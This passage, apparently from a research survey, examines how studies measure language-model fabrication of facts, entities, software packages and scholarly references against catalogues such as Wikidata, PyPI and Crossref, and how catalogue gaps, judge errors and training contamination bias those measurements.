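Galárraga and colleagues report that in 2016 Wikidata recorded a father for only 2% of the people it covered. DBpedia listed 6 of the 35 winners of the Dijkstra Prize, an award in computer science. They also cite a Google study that found that Freebase had no birthplace for 71% of the people in it.

Wikidata has grown since then, but large gaps remained in 2023. In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) counted 7.9 million people in Wikidata with no native language listed and 4.6 million with no citizenship listed. Wikidata had only about 265,000 statements giving a person's native language.

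These gaps vary with how many statements Wikidata has about a person. In the 2015 data, it had a birthplace for about 36% of people overall, but for about 90% of those among the 5% of entities with the most statements. The comparison is partly circular, because a record with many statements is more likely to include any given one. Lists of children, by contrast, were complete for about 54% of people overall but about 25% of those with the most statements, perhaps because the workers could find more about famous families online.

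Coverage also varies by region. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models choose subjects within set topics and write encyclopedia articles about them. Wikipedia had articles on 83% of the subjects a DeepSeek model chose for the US civil rights movement, but only 70% of those it chose for Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. The model's choice of subjects could explain part of the difference, but the difference fits the common criticism that Wikipedia covers Western topics more fully.

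### Human checks of answers missing from Wikidata

With gaps this large, a closed-world judge will label some true answers as fabrications. Two studies from 2023 show how often this can happen, using human checks of model answers to questions for which Wikidata had no value. The models are now old, and the researchers selected answers with high model probabilities, so the results do not describe typical answers.

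Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, checked 350 answers from versions of BERT, an early Google model, 50 for each of seven properties. The share judged true ranged from 22% for a product's manufacturer to 90% for a person's citizenship, and averaged about 71%. A closed-world evaluation, which treats any claim missing from the database as false, would have counted all 350 as fabrications.

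However, the 71% includes answers that seemed plausible but had no direct evidence. Only about 44% of the answers had evidence in their favour, and about 22% had evidence against them. The checkers used their own judgment for the remaining third and counted "unknown" as false.

In the other study, Veseli and colleagues checked 800 answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 on 16 properties and reported an overall accuracy of 90%. This average gives more weight to properties for which GPT-3 could add more statements to Wikidata. One property, the language a work is written in, accounts for two-thirds of the weight. The unweighted average across the 16 properties is 74%, and accuracy ranges from 14% for capitals to 100% for official languages.

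A missing value can sometimes suggest that no true value exists, as with capitals. Wikidata had about 111,000 statements about capitals, and the researchers found only 973 relevant places with no capital recorded. Some of those places may not have a capital, which would explain why most of GPT-3's answers were wrong. Wikidata also lacked the native languages of millions of people, who certainly have one, and 82% of the checked answers for native languages were judged correct or likely.

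Some of the correct answers were probably guesses based on people's names. BERT gave English as the native language of Marcus Adams, a player of Canadian football, although his Wikipedia article never mentions it. The two studies are therefore better evidence of gaps in Wikidata than of what models can recall about obscure people.

### Two versions of GPTKB

In those studies, the researchers chose the gaps that the answers filled. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) instead let a model choose both the entities and the facts. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for triples about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for triples about each named entity in its answer, and repeated this process to a depth of ten layers. The resulting database, GPTKB, contains 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities.

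Wikidata had records for only about 37% of these entities, so it could not be the only check. For each of 1,000 sampled triples, the researchers retrieved five search-result snippets and had a Llama model decide whether the snippets supported the triple. A year later, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presented a new version built from the stronger GPT-4.1, with about 100 million triples on 6.1 million entities, and again used an automatic check based on web search.

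| | Version 1 (GPT-4o mini) | Version 1.5 (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 31% | 75.5% |
| Plausible | 61% | 5.0% |
| Implausible | 1% | No such label |
| False | 7% | 19.5% |

The share judged true more than doubled, but the share judged false almost tripled. A better model would not normally produce more false triples, although this one also covered twice as many entities. The undecided share fell from 62% to 5%, which suggests that many triples judged true or false in the second evaluation would have been judged plausible in the first.

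The change of model probably also mattered. In the first study, Hu and colleagues compared several models on about 20,000 entities each. The web check confirmed 38% of triples from GPT-4o mini and 78% from the larger GPT-4o. Better recall may therefore account for much of the rise from 31% to 75.5%, but its share can't be calculated from those two figures.

The results do not show whether fabrication increased or decreased from version 1 to version 1.5. In version 1, the false share could be as low as 7%, if every undecided triple was true, or as high as 69%, if every one was false. In version 1.5, it is between 19.5% and 24.5%, if the judge's firm verdicts are right. A manual check of 100 triples from version 1.5 found 75 correct and 14 incorrect, so the automatic judge may have been a little too strict. Some of the remaining 11 could not be judged because they made no sense.

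*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports that researchers looked up 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0, a still newer version, and could not find 36.8% of them in Wikidata. Of the missing entities, 62.5% appeared only once in GPTKB 2.0, compared with 55.6% of all its entities, so they are somewhat more obscure than the rest, at least by the model's own output. The researchers take this as evidence that models can extend catalogues into the long tail, which assumes that the missing entities exist.

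### A million articles checked against Wikipedia

In the main part of the LLMpedia project, Saeed and Razniewski used a similar method to generate whole articles. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles without search, again starting with Vannevar Bush. Links in each article supplied the subjects of later ones. An article's distance from the first is the number of links, or hops, that the program followed to reach it.

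The researchers then sampled articles at each distance. A second model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. The program searched for that article using only the subject's name, so the generated text could not affect which evidence it found.

The judge could call a claim contradicted only if Wikipedia contained something incompatible with it. If the article had no information on the point, the claim counted as unverifiable. This rule applies the open-world assumption to text instead of a catalogue.

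The table shows the results for subjects with a Wikipedia article. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible share of false claims, assuming that the judge's verdicts are right. The share is lowest if every unverifiable claim is true and highest if every one is false.

| Hops from the first article | Subjects found in Wikipedia | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Possible false share |
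|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2–6% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 1–16% |
| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 1–20% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 1–27% |
| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 1–31% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 1–44% |

Supported claims fell steadily and unverifiable ones rose, while contradicted claims never exceeded 2%. The first row covers only ten articles, but the trend is just as clear from the second hop onward.

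In a separate random sample of 1,000 articles, 567 subjects had a Wikipedia article. On average, 68.4% of the claims about them were supported, 1.2% were contradicted and 30.5% were unverifiable. For the other 433 subjects, the researchers searched selected websites, including other encyclopedias, news agencies and government sites. They found usable pages for 311 subjects, for whom 57.6% of the claims were supported, 0.6% were contradicted and 41.8% were unverifiable.

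### Was the model inventing more?

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model did not make more false claims as it moved away from the first article. In their view, the model still had knowledge of the more distant subjects, but Wikipedia contained too little about them to confirm it.

The figures are consistent with that reading but do not establish it. If one in four unverifiable claims were false at every distance, the false share would rise from 3% at the first hop to about 12% at the sixth, even though the contradicted share fell from 2% to 1%.

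The low contradicted share is weak evidence because an article can contradict a false claim only if it covers the same point. If a model writes that Ivar Holm founded the Tarnholt Museum, a long article that names the town council as sole founder contradicts the claim. A three-sentence article that never mentions the founding leaves it unverifiable. If articles become shorter with distance, the judge will catch a smaller share of false claims, and fabrication could increase without any rise in contradictions. Even a long article would leave some false claims uncontradicted, because few articles state that a museum did *not* win a particular award.

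The researchers also link the rise in unverifiable claims to the falling share of subjects with Wikipedia articles. But the table's percentages cover only subjects with an article, so missing articles cannot directly explain the rise. Either the remaining articles contained less of what the model wrote about, or the model wrote more that was untrue, or both.

A comparison between models suggests that the shortage of evidence is not the whole explanation. Saeed and Razniewski also had DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B write about 120,000 articles each, and compared them with GPT-5 mini on 1,000 subjects that all three had covered. The judge used the same Wikipedia articles for each model and found support for 88.6% of GPT-5 mini's claims, 85.8% of DeepSeek's and 79.1% of Llama's. Based on the published scores, about 10% of GPT-5 mini's claims and about 17% of Llama's were unverifiable.

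The evidence was the same for both models, so the extra unverifiable claims must come from what Llama wrote. Llama could have included more true details that Wikipedia omits. But among the claims that Wikipedia could settle, about 5% of Llama's were contradicted, compared with 1.5% of GPT-5 mini's. Llama's unverifiable claims are therefore probably false more often than GPT-5 mini's, too.

Some evidence supports the researchers' interpretation. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), their later paper about the project's website, describes an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, four hops from the first article. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and left six unverifiable. The selected websites supported five of those six. This shows that unverifiable claims can be mostly true, but there is far more online documentation of an academic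 conference than of a small museum.

The web results for the random sample also support their argument. The selected websites supported about the same share of claims for subjects without a Wikipedia article (57.6%) as for the whole sample (56.5%). However, both figures leave out subjects for which the program found no usable pages, and those subjects were probably among the most obscure.

The false share probably rose with distance, though by an unknown amount. Facts that a short article leaves out tend to be less widely reported, and models do worse on such facts in the studies of rarity described earlier. The later paper describes the unverifiable claims as either obscure knowledge or plausible hallucination and adds that "the evidence cannot tell", but elsewhere it repeats that the model was not asserting more falsehoods.

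The researchers also treat unverifiable claims inconsistently. They compare the 68.4% of claims that were supported with GPT-5 mini's score of about 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and conclude that exams overstate how reliable models are in longer texts. This comparison counts unverifiable claims as failures, but the researchers' explanation of the trend treats them as knowledge.

The range of 1% to 44% also depends on the judge. One person reviewed 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind, using the same Wikipedia text. The reviewer agreed with 88% of the "supported" verdicts, 94% of the "unverifiable" ones and 82% of the "contradicted" ones. (The totals are inconsistent, because 82% agreement implies at least 27 contradicted claims, while the reviewer's total for that label is 24.)

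Even a small error rate in the "unverifiable" label could more than double the contradicted share. The reviewer disagreed with two of those 33 verdicts. If both claims were contradicted, and the same error rate held throughout the random sample, about 1.8 percentage points would move from unverifiable to contradicted, raising the contradicted share from 1.2% to 3.0%. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the claims might instead have been supported.

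The share of contradicted claims also differed between runs. In a smaller run with the same writing settings, 4.5% of claims were contradicted and 6.0% were unverifiable. The 4.5% is higher than the contradicted share at any distance in the main run, and the paper does not explain why.

Researchers could narrow the range and correct the measured rate by checking a random sample of the unverifiable claims by hand. They would need to consult local newspapers, archives or the institutions themselves, because another web search would often leave the same gaps.

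### What tests limited to documented entities miss

Treating every missing record as an error overstates fabrication, but leaving out entities without records usually understates it. Entities with records, especially those with Wikipedia articles, tend to have more written about them, so models answer questions about them more accurately. Suppose that 40 of a country's 100 museums have records, and that a model fabricates the founding year for 30% of those 40 and 60% of the others. A test built from the records would give a fabrication rate of 30%, while the rate for all 100 museums is 48%.

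*WildHallucinations* (2024) was an early attempt to test models on entities that users actually ask about. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues took 7,917 names from one million chatbot conversations, asked 15 models for a paragraph about each, and compared the claims with web pages found through Google. About 52% of the entities had no Wikipedia page among their sources. Wikipedia covered science and history best, and newer or more specialised subjects less well.

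All eight models in the researchers' comparison scored lower on entities without a Wikipedia page. The score was the share of entities for which a model answered and the web pages supported every claim. An abstention and an answer with one unsupported claim both scored zero, so the lower scores do not show how often the models fabricated facts. The two models with web search also scored lower, which suggests that gaps in parametric knowledge are not the only cause. Online evidence about these entities may also be thinner or less consistent.

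The researchers reviewed claims marked as unsupported, covering 50 entities and three models, and found that 19% to 27% were not real mistakes. The program had either failed to retrieve the relevant passage or misjudged it. They did not report this error rate separately for entities with and without Wikipedia pages, so it is unclear how much of the gap in scores came from the evidence.

*WildHallucinations* also left out some of the hardest cases, because Zhao and colleagues removed names with several meanings and entities for which they found no usable web pages. Removing the entities without usable pages made automatic checking possible, but models had probably seen the least text about them.

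Veseli and colleagues found a similar effect with BERT. They tested it on LAMA, an older test whose subjects all have Wikipedia pages, and on a random sample of Wikidata statements. For each property, they measured the largest share of questions that BERT could answer while keeping 90% of its answers correct.

| Property | LAMA | Random Wikidata sample |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 86% | 3% |
| Developer | 64% | 4% |
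| Headquarters | 52% | 4% |
| Native language | 68% | 61% |

The drop is largest where the answer is hard to guess, but obscurity does not explain all of it. LAMA included only single-token answers, while the random sample also included longer ones, which BERT could not produce in this test.

Even a random sample of Wikidata leaves out entities that have no record there. Test builders can reduce this bias by drawing some entities from sources that list them regardless of fame, such as a national register of museums, and checking the answers against official documents. They can also publish how many entities they removed at each step, as Braslavski and colleagues did for rivers. A fabrication rate from that river test applies to only about 4% of the rivers in Wikidata, and the rate for the rest could be much higher.

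## Can a catalogue show that something does not exist?

Models invent whole entities as well as facts about real ones. A model asked for maritime museums in Denmark might list the Tarnholt Museum alongside a "Skarholm Ship Museum" that never existed. If a tester searches a catalogue and finds only the first name, the missing entry shows that the second museum does not exist only if a museum has to be listed there to exist. If the catalogue just describes what its editors found, they may have missed a real museum.

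### Package registries

A software package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers install by name. The usual installer for Python looks up the name in a registry called PyPI, and the one for JavaScript uses npm. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails. A failed lookup therefore shows that the package does not exist for practical purposes, provided the tester searches for the right name as of the right date.

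Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, had trouble with both conditions. Churilov gave five recent models about 40,000 programming prompts each and collected the package names in their answers. Early versions of the study compared these names with lists that predated the experiment, so packages registered in between counted as inventions. The version from November 2026 queries the live registries by two methods, repeats the queries at least 12 hours later, and counts a name as absent only if every query fails to find it. It also compares each package's creation date with the time of the answer, so a package registered after the model named it still counts as an invention. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) instead collects release dates and reconstructs the list of packages for any given day.

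A package's name in a program can also differ from its name in the registry. Python programmers write "import yaml" to use a package that PyPI lists as PyYAML. The early versions reported 127 names that all five models had invented, but 26 of these were correct import names of this kind. Churilov's corrections lowered every model's measured fabrication rate by about a fifth.

The corrected rates range from 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions, close to those of the best commercial models in 2024. How a model ranks also depends on the denominator. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention, 5.0%, but the lowest share of responses containing an invented package, 2.2%, partly because it refused or returned no usable code for 32% of the prompts.

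Finding a package name in the registry proves less than failing to find it, because anyone can register a package, and attackers can use names that models tend to invent to spread malicious code. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the package names that small local models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes, so a simple existence check would have passed those names. Registries also delete packages, so a name that is missing today may have existed when someone wrote the training text. At least 23 names in Churilov's study had once hosted malware.

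### A failed lookup in Wikidata

In Wikidata, by contrast, a missing record may mean only that nobody has added one. GPTKB 2.0, a database built from the output of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, shows how much this matters. As described earlier, its developers could not find 36.8% of 1,000 sampled entities in Wikidata. They then looked for web evidence of the missing ones. The counts below follow from the percentages in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*:

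| Web check of entities missing from Wikidata | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | 90.5% | 333 |
| Plausible but not confirmed | 4.9% | 18 |
| Unverifiable | 4.6% | 17 |
| Total | 100% | 368 |

A tester who relied on Wikidata alone would report 368 invented entities per 1,000. If the web check is right that 333 of these exist, at most 35 are invented, and the Wikidata lookup overstates the number at least tenfold. If only the 17 unverifiable entities are invented, it overstates the number about 22-fold.

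The web check also has errors. For example, the researchers labelled "God and Fatherland" unverifiable. GPT-5.1 had described it as the English version of the Colombian Air Force's motto, and a phrase like that could be genuine even if no web page confirms it. The checkers also read the model's own description of each entity, which may have made some doubtful matches look convincing. Even when an entity is real, the model's statements about it can be false.

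A missing record is still weak evidence of invention. People found 4.6% of the GPTKB entities missing from Wikidata to be unverifiable, compared with 2% of a separate sample of 200 GPTKB entities that included those with and without Wikidata records.

A failed lookup is also stronger evidence of invention when the model invents names more often. Suppose Wikidata lacks 40% of the real museums a model might name. If 5 of 100 names are inventions, 38 of the 95 real museums also lack a record, so inventions account for only 5 of the 43 failed lookups (12%). If 50 of the 100 are inventions, only 20 real museums lack a record, and inventions account for 50 of the 70 failed lookups (71%). With a complete registry, inventions would account for every failed lookup in both cases. GPTKB's developers told GPT-5.1 to return an empty list for any subject it did not know, which probably kept inventions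 rare. The tenfold overstatement would therefore not apply to a model that invents names freely.

Web archives have gaps as well. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counts a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, has no copy of the page. By this rule, 3% to 13% of the links from ten models and research agents were invented. The researchers call these figures lower bounds, but they acknowledge that the archive never visited some real pages, which pushes the figures up.

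### Checking a scholarly reference

Most scholarly papers have a DOI, a permanent identifier that the publisher registers. The DOI system can show that nobody has registered a given DOI, but not that a paper does not exist. Some papers have no DOI, including 30% of the highly cited AI papers in a benchmark from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. A model can also cite a real paper and get one digit of its DOI wrong. *MagTrace* (2026) therefore tests separately whether the identifier works and whether the paper exists.

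A working identifier does not prove that a reference is genuine either. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 invented references that the AI-detection company GPTZero had found in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari judged 66 to be entirely invented and 27 to be altered versions of real references. In four others, the main fault was an identifier that led to a different paper. Another 29 of the 100 had this as a secondary fault. Someone who clicked on such a link would see a real paper and might not notice that its title and authors did not match the reference.

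The alternative is to search by title. A program extracts the title from the reference, finds the closest title in a catalogue and accepts it as a match if the two are similar enough. A loose threshold accepts invented titles that resemble real ones, while a strict one rejects real papers because of a typing error or a missing subtitle. *MagTrace* looks up titles in Crossref, the main DOI registration agency for scholarly works, and then in OpenAlex, because Crossref covers older papers poorly. It left 41 of 589 references (7%) unscored because their closest match was too similar to reject but too different to accept.

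*Hallucination Detector* (2026), which describes a tool for checking references, reports that invented references often had titles similar to real ones, and that author lists distinguished the two better. The tool searches only one catalogue, Semantic Scholar. A genuine paper scores zero and looks invented if the catalogue lacks it, or fails to return it because the tool has sent too many requests.

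Lookups often fail for real papers. Rao and Callison-Burch tried to retrieve records for 1,131 versions of 997 papers selected from OpenAlex. They obtained valid records for 84.4% of the versions, but for only 49.4% of those in medicine, largely because their retrieval tool could not get past journal paywalls. PubMed, a catalogue of medical research, could supply reliable details for many of the medical papers, so these failures came from the tool rather than from a lack of records in every catalogue.

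A reference can also look wrong because it describes a different version of a paper. About 45% of the quantum computing papers had both a preprint and a journal version, which can have different years and venues.

One way to find a paper that a catalogue lacks is to look for other papers that cite it. But according to *OpenAlex* (2025), OpenAlex discards references to documents it does not index, so a genuine but unindexed report may leave no trace there even if many papers cite it.

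### From 464 candidates to 30 confirmed cases

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) show that many suspicious references have ordinary explanations. They tried to match 113,588 references from computing-education papers published since 2021 to the catalogue of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher in the field. About 65% had no match, presumably because most of these cited works from other publishers.

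The researchers then looked for suspicious references in both groups:

| | Matched to an ACM record | No ACM match |
|---|---|---|
| All references | 39,620 | 73,968 |
| Selected for closer checking | 828 whose authors seemed to differ from the record | 904 that seemed to cite a computing-education venue |
| Remaining candidates | 225 with errors in the authors | 239 with no title match in Semantic Scholar |

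Together, these gave 464 candidates. The researchers searched for each one online, and a second person checked those without a credible record. They confirmed a case only if repeated searches found no valid record for the reference and it contained demonstrably false details. Thirty references in 14 papers met this standard, or 6.5% of the candidates, so counting every candidate as fabricated would have overstated the number of fabricated references about fifteenfold.

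Many of the apparent author errors came from the catalogue. In 229 of the 828 cases in the first column, the published paper had the correct reference but ACM's data contained an altered version, such as "Ches nevar" for the surname Chesñevar. Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 cited committee reports, which people list in many different ways. Even among the 225 remaining candidates, the most common error was a missing author, a mistake people often make.

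Of the 30 confirmed cases, 13 were entirely invented and 17 combined a real title with false details, always including at least one false author. One of these 17 gave the correct title, venue and DOI of a paper on AI code generation but attributed it to three prominent researchers who had not written it. Checking only the title or DOI would have missed the false authors.

The true number is probably higher than 30, because the researchers did not follow up most of the unmatched references. They also saw only the published papers, not the authors' conversations with a model. They attribute the errors to language models because of the kind of false detail involved and because every confirmed case appeared in 2025 or 2026.

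### An audit of 111 million references

Millions of references are too many to check by hand, so *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much the share of untraceable references had risen since language models came into wide use. The study examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint collections arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, which collects journal articles.

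The researchers first searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which left 4.9% of the references unmatched. A language model then identified references to non-academic sources, such as news articles. Removing these lowered the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the remaining titles again and repeating the search lowered it to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or several papers citing the same title.

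Some genuine references still remain unmatched, so the researchers used the unmatched rate from the years before language models became common as a baseline. For example, if 1.0% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% in 2025, the estimated share of invented references would be 0.4%. The actual estimates for August 2025 were 0.39% for arXiv, 0.21% for bioRxiv, 1.91% for SSRN and 0.27% for PubMed Central. Assuming the trends continued to the end of the year, they estimate that papers in the four collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

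This method estimates how many references are invented but does not show which ones. It assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their earlier level. If authors began citing more new papers that the catalogues had not yet added, the estimate would be too high. Two findings support the researchers' interpretation. The unmatched share was stable until late 2022, and subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had higher rates of invented references (a correlation of 0.44).

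Other features of the method make the estimate too low. It checks only whether a title exists, so it would miss references like the 17 with real titles in the computing-education study. It could also accept an invented title that several papers have copied. Ansari found a case of such copying, tracing one of the NeurIPS references to an early version of another paper.

The estimates are shares of all references in the papers, and people probably chose or checked most of those references themselves. The estimates therefore don't measure how often a model fabricates references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they generated.

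### Asking about invented entities

A tester can avoid much of this searching by inventing the entity. If the Skarholm Ship Museum does not exist, any founding year a model gives for it is false, and the tester needs no gold answer. Because no answer can be correct, the fabrication rates per question and per miss are the same, and the rate per answer is always 100%. The test therefore measures only how often a model abstains.

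Bang and colleagues included two tests of this kind in HalluLens. For the first, they mixed words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to create 8,000 new names, such as "Penapis lusitanica". They checked that each name was absent from the taxonomic database ITIS or a list of 250,000 medicines. For the second, language models made up 1,950 businesses, events and products, including a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and the researchers used a web search to rule out real ones.

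Neither check is as conclusive as looking up a name in a package registry. ITIS had about 145,000 records, while biologists have named well over a million species. A random combination of words is unlikely to match one of the missing species, so these gaps probably caused few errors. Storyhouse is a more plausible name for a real bookstore, and a small shop might have no website.

*PhantomBench* covers more than 60,000 invented terms and entities. Its developers combined parts of real names, then discarded every result that appeared in Dolma, the text collection described earlier. They asked six open models with 7 to 12 billion weights about each name in several ways. On average, the models failed to abstain on 33.4% of questions about what a name meant, but on only 16.2% of questions about whether the thing existed. A question about meaning implies that the thing is real, and the models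 often answered as if it were. Rates differed widely between models. Across all the questions, Gemma 3 12B failed to abstain 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3%.

Something can exist without appearing in Dolma, since the collection ends in 2023 and covers only part of what people have written. Some of the invented terms also have an obvious meaning. A doctor could reasonably take "levamisole dermatitis" to mean skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole, but a model that gave this explanation without expressing doubt would count as hallucinating.

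### Do these tests predict answers about rare entities?

The PhantomBench paper argues that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones. It compares how often models abstain on invented concepts with how often they abstain on real concepts that appear at most 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the two rates had a correlation of 0.755, while the correlation between the rates for invented and common concepts was 0.322. This is good evidence that models that abstain more often on invented concepts also tend to abstain more often on rare ones. It does not show how often their answers about rare concepts are wrong, because some of those answers will be correct.

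HalluLens allows a more direct comparison, because Bang and colleagues also asked the same 13 models short questions about real subjects from Wikipedia. The last column below is calculated from their published rates:

| Model | Accepted mixed names | Accepted made-up businesses, events and products | Wrong answers per question on real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11% | 2% | 12% |
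| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 11% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 78% | 75% |

GPT-4o accepted invented names more often than Qwen2.5-14B, but gave far fewer wrong answers about real subjects because it knew more of the facts. Still, the average acceptance rate and the rate of wrong answers ranked all 13 models similarly (Spearman correlation of about 0.84). The tests therefore reflect a general willingness to answer, but can be misleading about a particular model. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the real subjects were not especially rare.

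Invented names may also be easier to recognise as unfamiliar. PhantomBench includes "Hama Battle of Fort", which reads like a scrambled phrase, and human raters found its invented entities less specific than real ones. A model may have learned the name of a real but rare entity and a few facts about it, then invent the rest, as GPT-4o did with Hackergame. A model could therefore abstain on every invented museum and still give a false founding year for the Tarnholt Museum.

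Refusing questions can lower a model's acceptance rate even if the model cannot tell real entities from invented ones. This happened with the Gemma models in HalluLens, which declined questions about medicines whether or not the medicine existed.

A better test would mix invented entities with real ones of the same kind and ask about both in the same way. Package registries suit this test because researchers can check whether a name existed on the day they ran it. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), researchers told 17 models that they needed to use "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that does not exist on npm, and 16 treated it as real. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. Adding real packages with very few downloads would show whether a model that rejects invented names can also answer correctly about rare ones, or rejects every name it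 does not recognise.

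## What if the model was trained on the catalogue?

Developers train models on much of the public web, including open catalogues and the many sites that copy them. A tester who takes gold answers from Wikidata may therefore be asking about records in the model's training data. Exposure to test material is contamination when it changes what the test measures, so whether training on the catalogue counts depends on what the tester wants to know.

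The model's training data may include the Tarnholt Museum's record, or a web page copied from it. The data may also include the test itself, with the question about the founding year printed beside the answer, "1921". A language model may have generated the record and fabricated the year used as the gold answer. The tester may also have used one of the models being compared to write or select the question, or to grade the answers.

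### When the model has read the records

*Common Corpus* (2025), which describes an open collection of pretraining text, reports that developers had hardly used Wikidata to train language models before, partly because it stores its triples as codes. The project turned the whole database into plain sequences of words, such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training* (2020) had already converted about 45 million English triples into 18 million sentences. A model augmented with those sentences did better on general questions and on LAMA, the fact test described earlier.

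Outsiders rarely know which commercial models were trained on such text, but a model can learn the same facts from other sources. Calderon and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia because developers are likely to favour it in pretraining, and Wikidata shares much of Wikipedia's content.

None of this is a fault in a test of parametric knowledge. A model cannot deduce that the Tarnholt Museum opened in 1921, so it can know the year only by having read it. A test that removed every fact the model had read would measure only guessing and abstention. Li excluded machine-learning researchers as "contamination-prone", but a model that has read a lot about a researcher does know about that researcher. A better reason to exclude them is that they are unusual, so results for them would not apply to computer scientists in general.

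Training on a fact does not guarantee that a model can recall it. Gottesman and colleagues trained their LMEnt models on up to six passes over English Wikipedia, then tested them on PopQA. The models answered 66% of questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together in the text, but only 7.4% of all questions. OLMo-2-1B, which has a similar number of weights but was trained on far more text, answered 13.9%. These models are small, and Wikipedia may not contain every fact in PopQA, but a few passes over it were not enough for the LMEnt models to learn most of the rare facts.

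Training on the catalogue biases the results when a researcher extends them to facts found only outside catalogues. Suppose two obscure museums each appear on three web pages, and only one has a Wikidata record. A model trained on Wikidata has been trained on a fourth document about that museum, which gives its full name. Gottesman and colleagues found that models learn facts better from text that names an entity explicitly. One more document about the Louvre would make almost no difference. Training on the catalogue should therefore reduce fabrication most for obscure entities that have records. A test built from the same catalogue would understate how much models fabricate about equally obscure entities without records.

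The size of this effect is unknown. It may be smaller for text like Common Corpus, which repeats each record in every available language and so probably contains more copies of records about famous entities. Researchers could measure it by comparing museums that have records with museums that don't, matched by the number of other web pages they appear on.

### When the model repeats the catalogue's mistakes

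Training on the catalogue also biases the results when the catalogue is wrong. For example, a model that had memorised Wikidata's founding year for Makran Medical College would have received credit for a false answer until Li corrected the gold answer.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 30 of the gold answers are wrong. Model V learned 60% of the catalogue's values, including mistakes. Model W learned the true values for the same 60% from other sources. Both models guess wrongly on the remaining 400 questions.

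| | Model V (learned from the catalogue) | Model W (learned from other sources) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers marked wrong | 400 | 418 |
| Answers actually false | 418 | 400 |
| Measured fabrications per question | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| True fabrications per question | 41.8% | 40.0% |

The test ranks the two models in the wrong order. The difference is small here because only 3% of the gold answers are wrong, but it would grow in any group of questions with a higher share of wrong gold answers.

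Models do not always copy Wikidata, since Kimi K2.5 correctly answered the questions whose gold answers Li later fixed. But Li's audit could easily have missed copying, because it covered only the three hardest tiers. If several models repeated a false gold answer, the question would have looked easy and landed in a lower tier. A more direct check would be to collect mistakes found only in Wikidata and count how often each model repeats them.

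### When the model has read the test

If a model was trained on a copy of Wikidata, the museums in a test still represent the rest, because the copy also contains thousands that the tester did not pick. A model trained on a leaked test that pairs the Tarnholt question with "1921" may well know that year, but its answer no longer indicates how it would do on other museums, because the leak contains only the sample.

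For example, a model might fabricate answers to 50% of questions about obscure museums. If it then trains on a file with 100 of those questions and their answers, its measured fabrication rate on those 100 questions might fall to 10%, while its rate for all other obscure museums stays at 50%.

Li's paper is inconsistent about this risk. In one passage, Li recommends keeping the questions private and releasing only the method and software, but in others Li announces the release of the full question set and every model's raw responses. The paper also prints three sample questions with answers for each tier, including the country of Tadekho Hill (Canada) from the hardest tier.

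### When models write the records

Zenodo, a repository run by CERN, gives real DOIs to papers that users upload. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, searched Zenodo for two journal titles that have no entry in Crossref. They found 1,655 records that they judged to have invented authors, although they cannot rule out that some of the names belong to real researchers. The records had publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the DOI agency DataCite registered 99% of them in March and April 2026.

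The most frequent author, with 77 papers, was "Elena Vasquez". When Brzozowski and Chung asked Claude Sonnet 4 to invent a single expert, it used this name in 66% of its responses. If a model named Elena Vasquez as a real materials scientist, a tester who looked her up could find dozens of papers and conclude that she exists. False records like these lower the measured fabrication rate.

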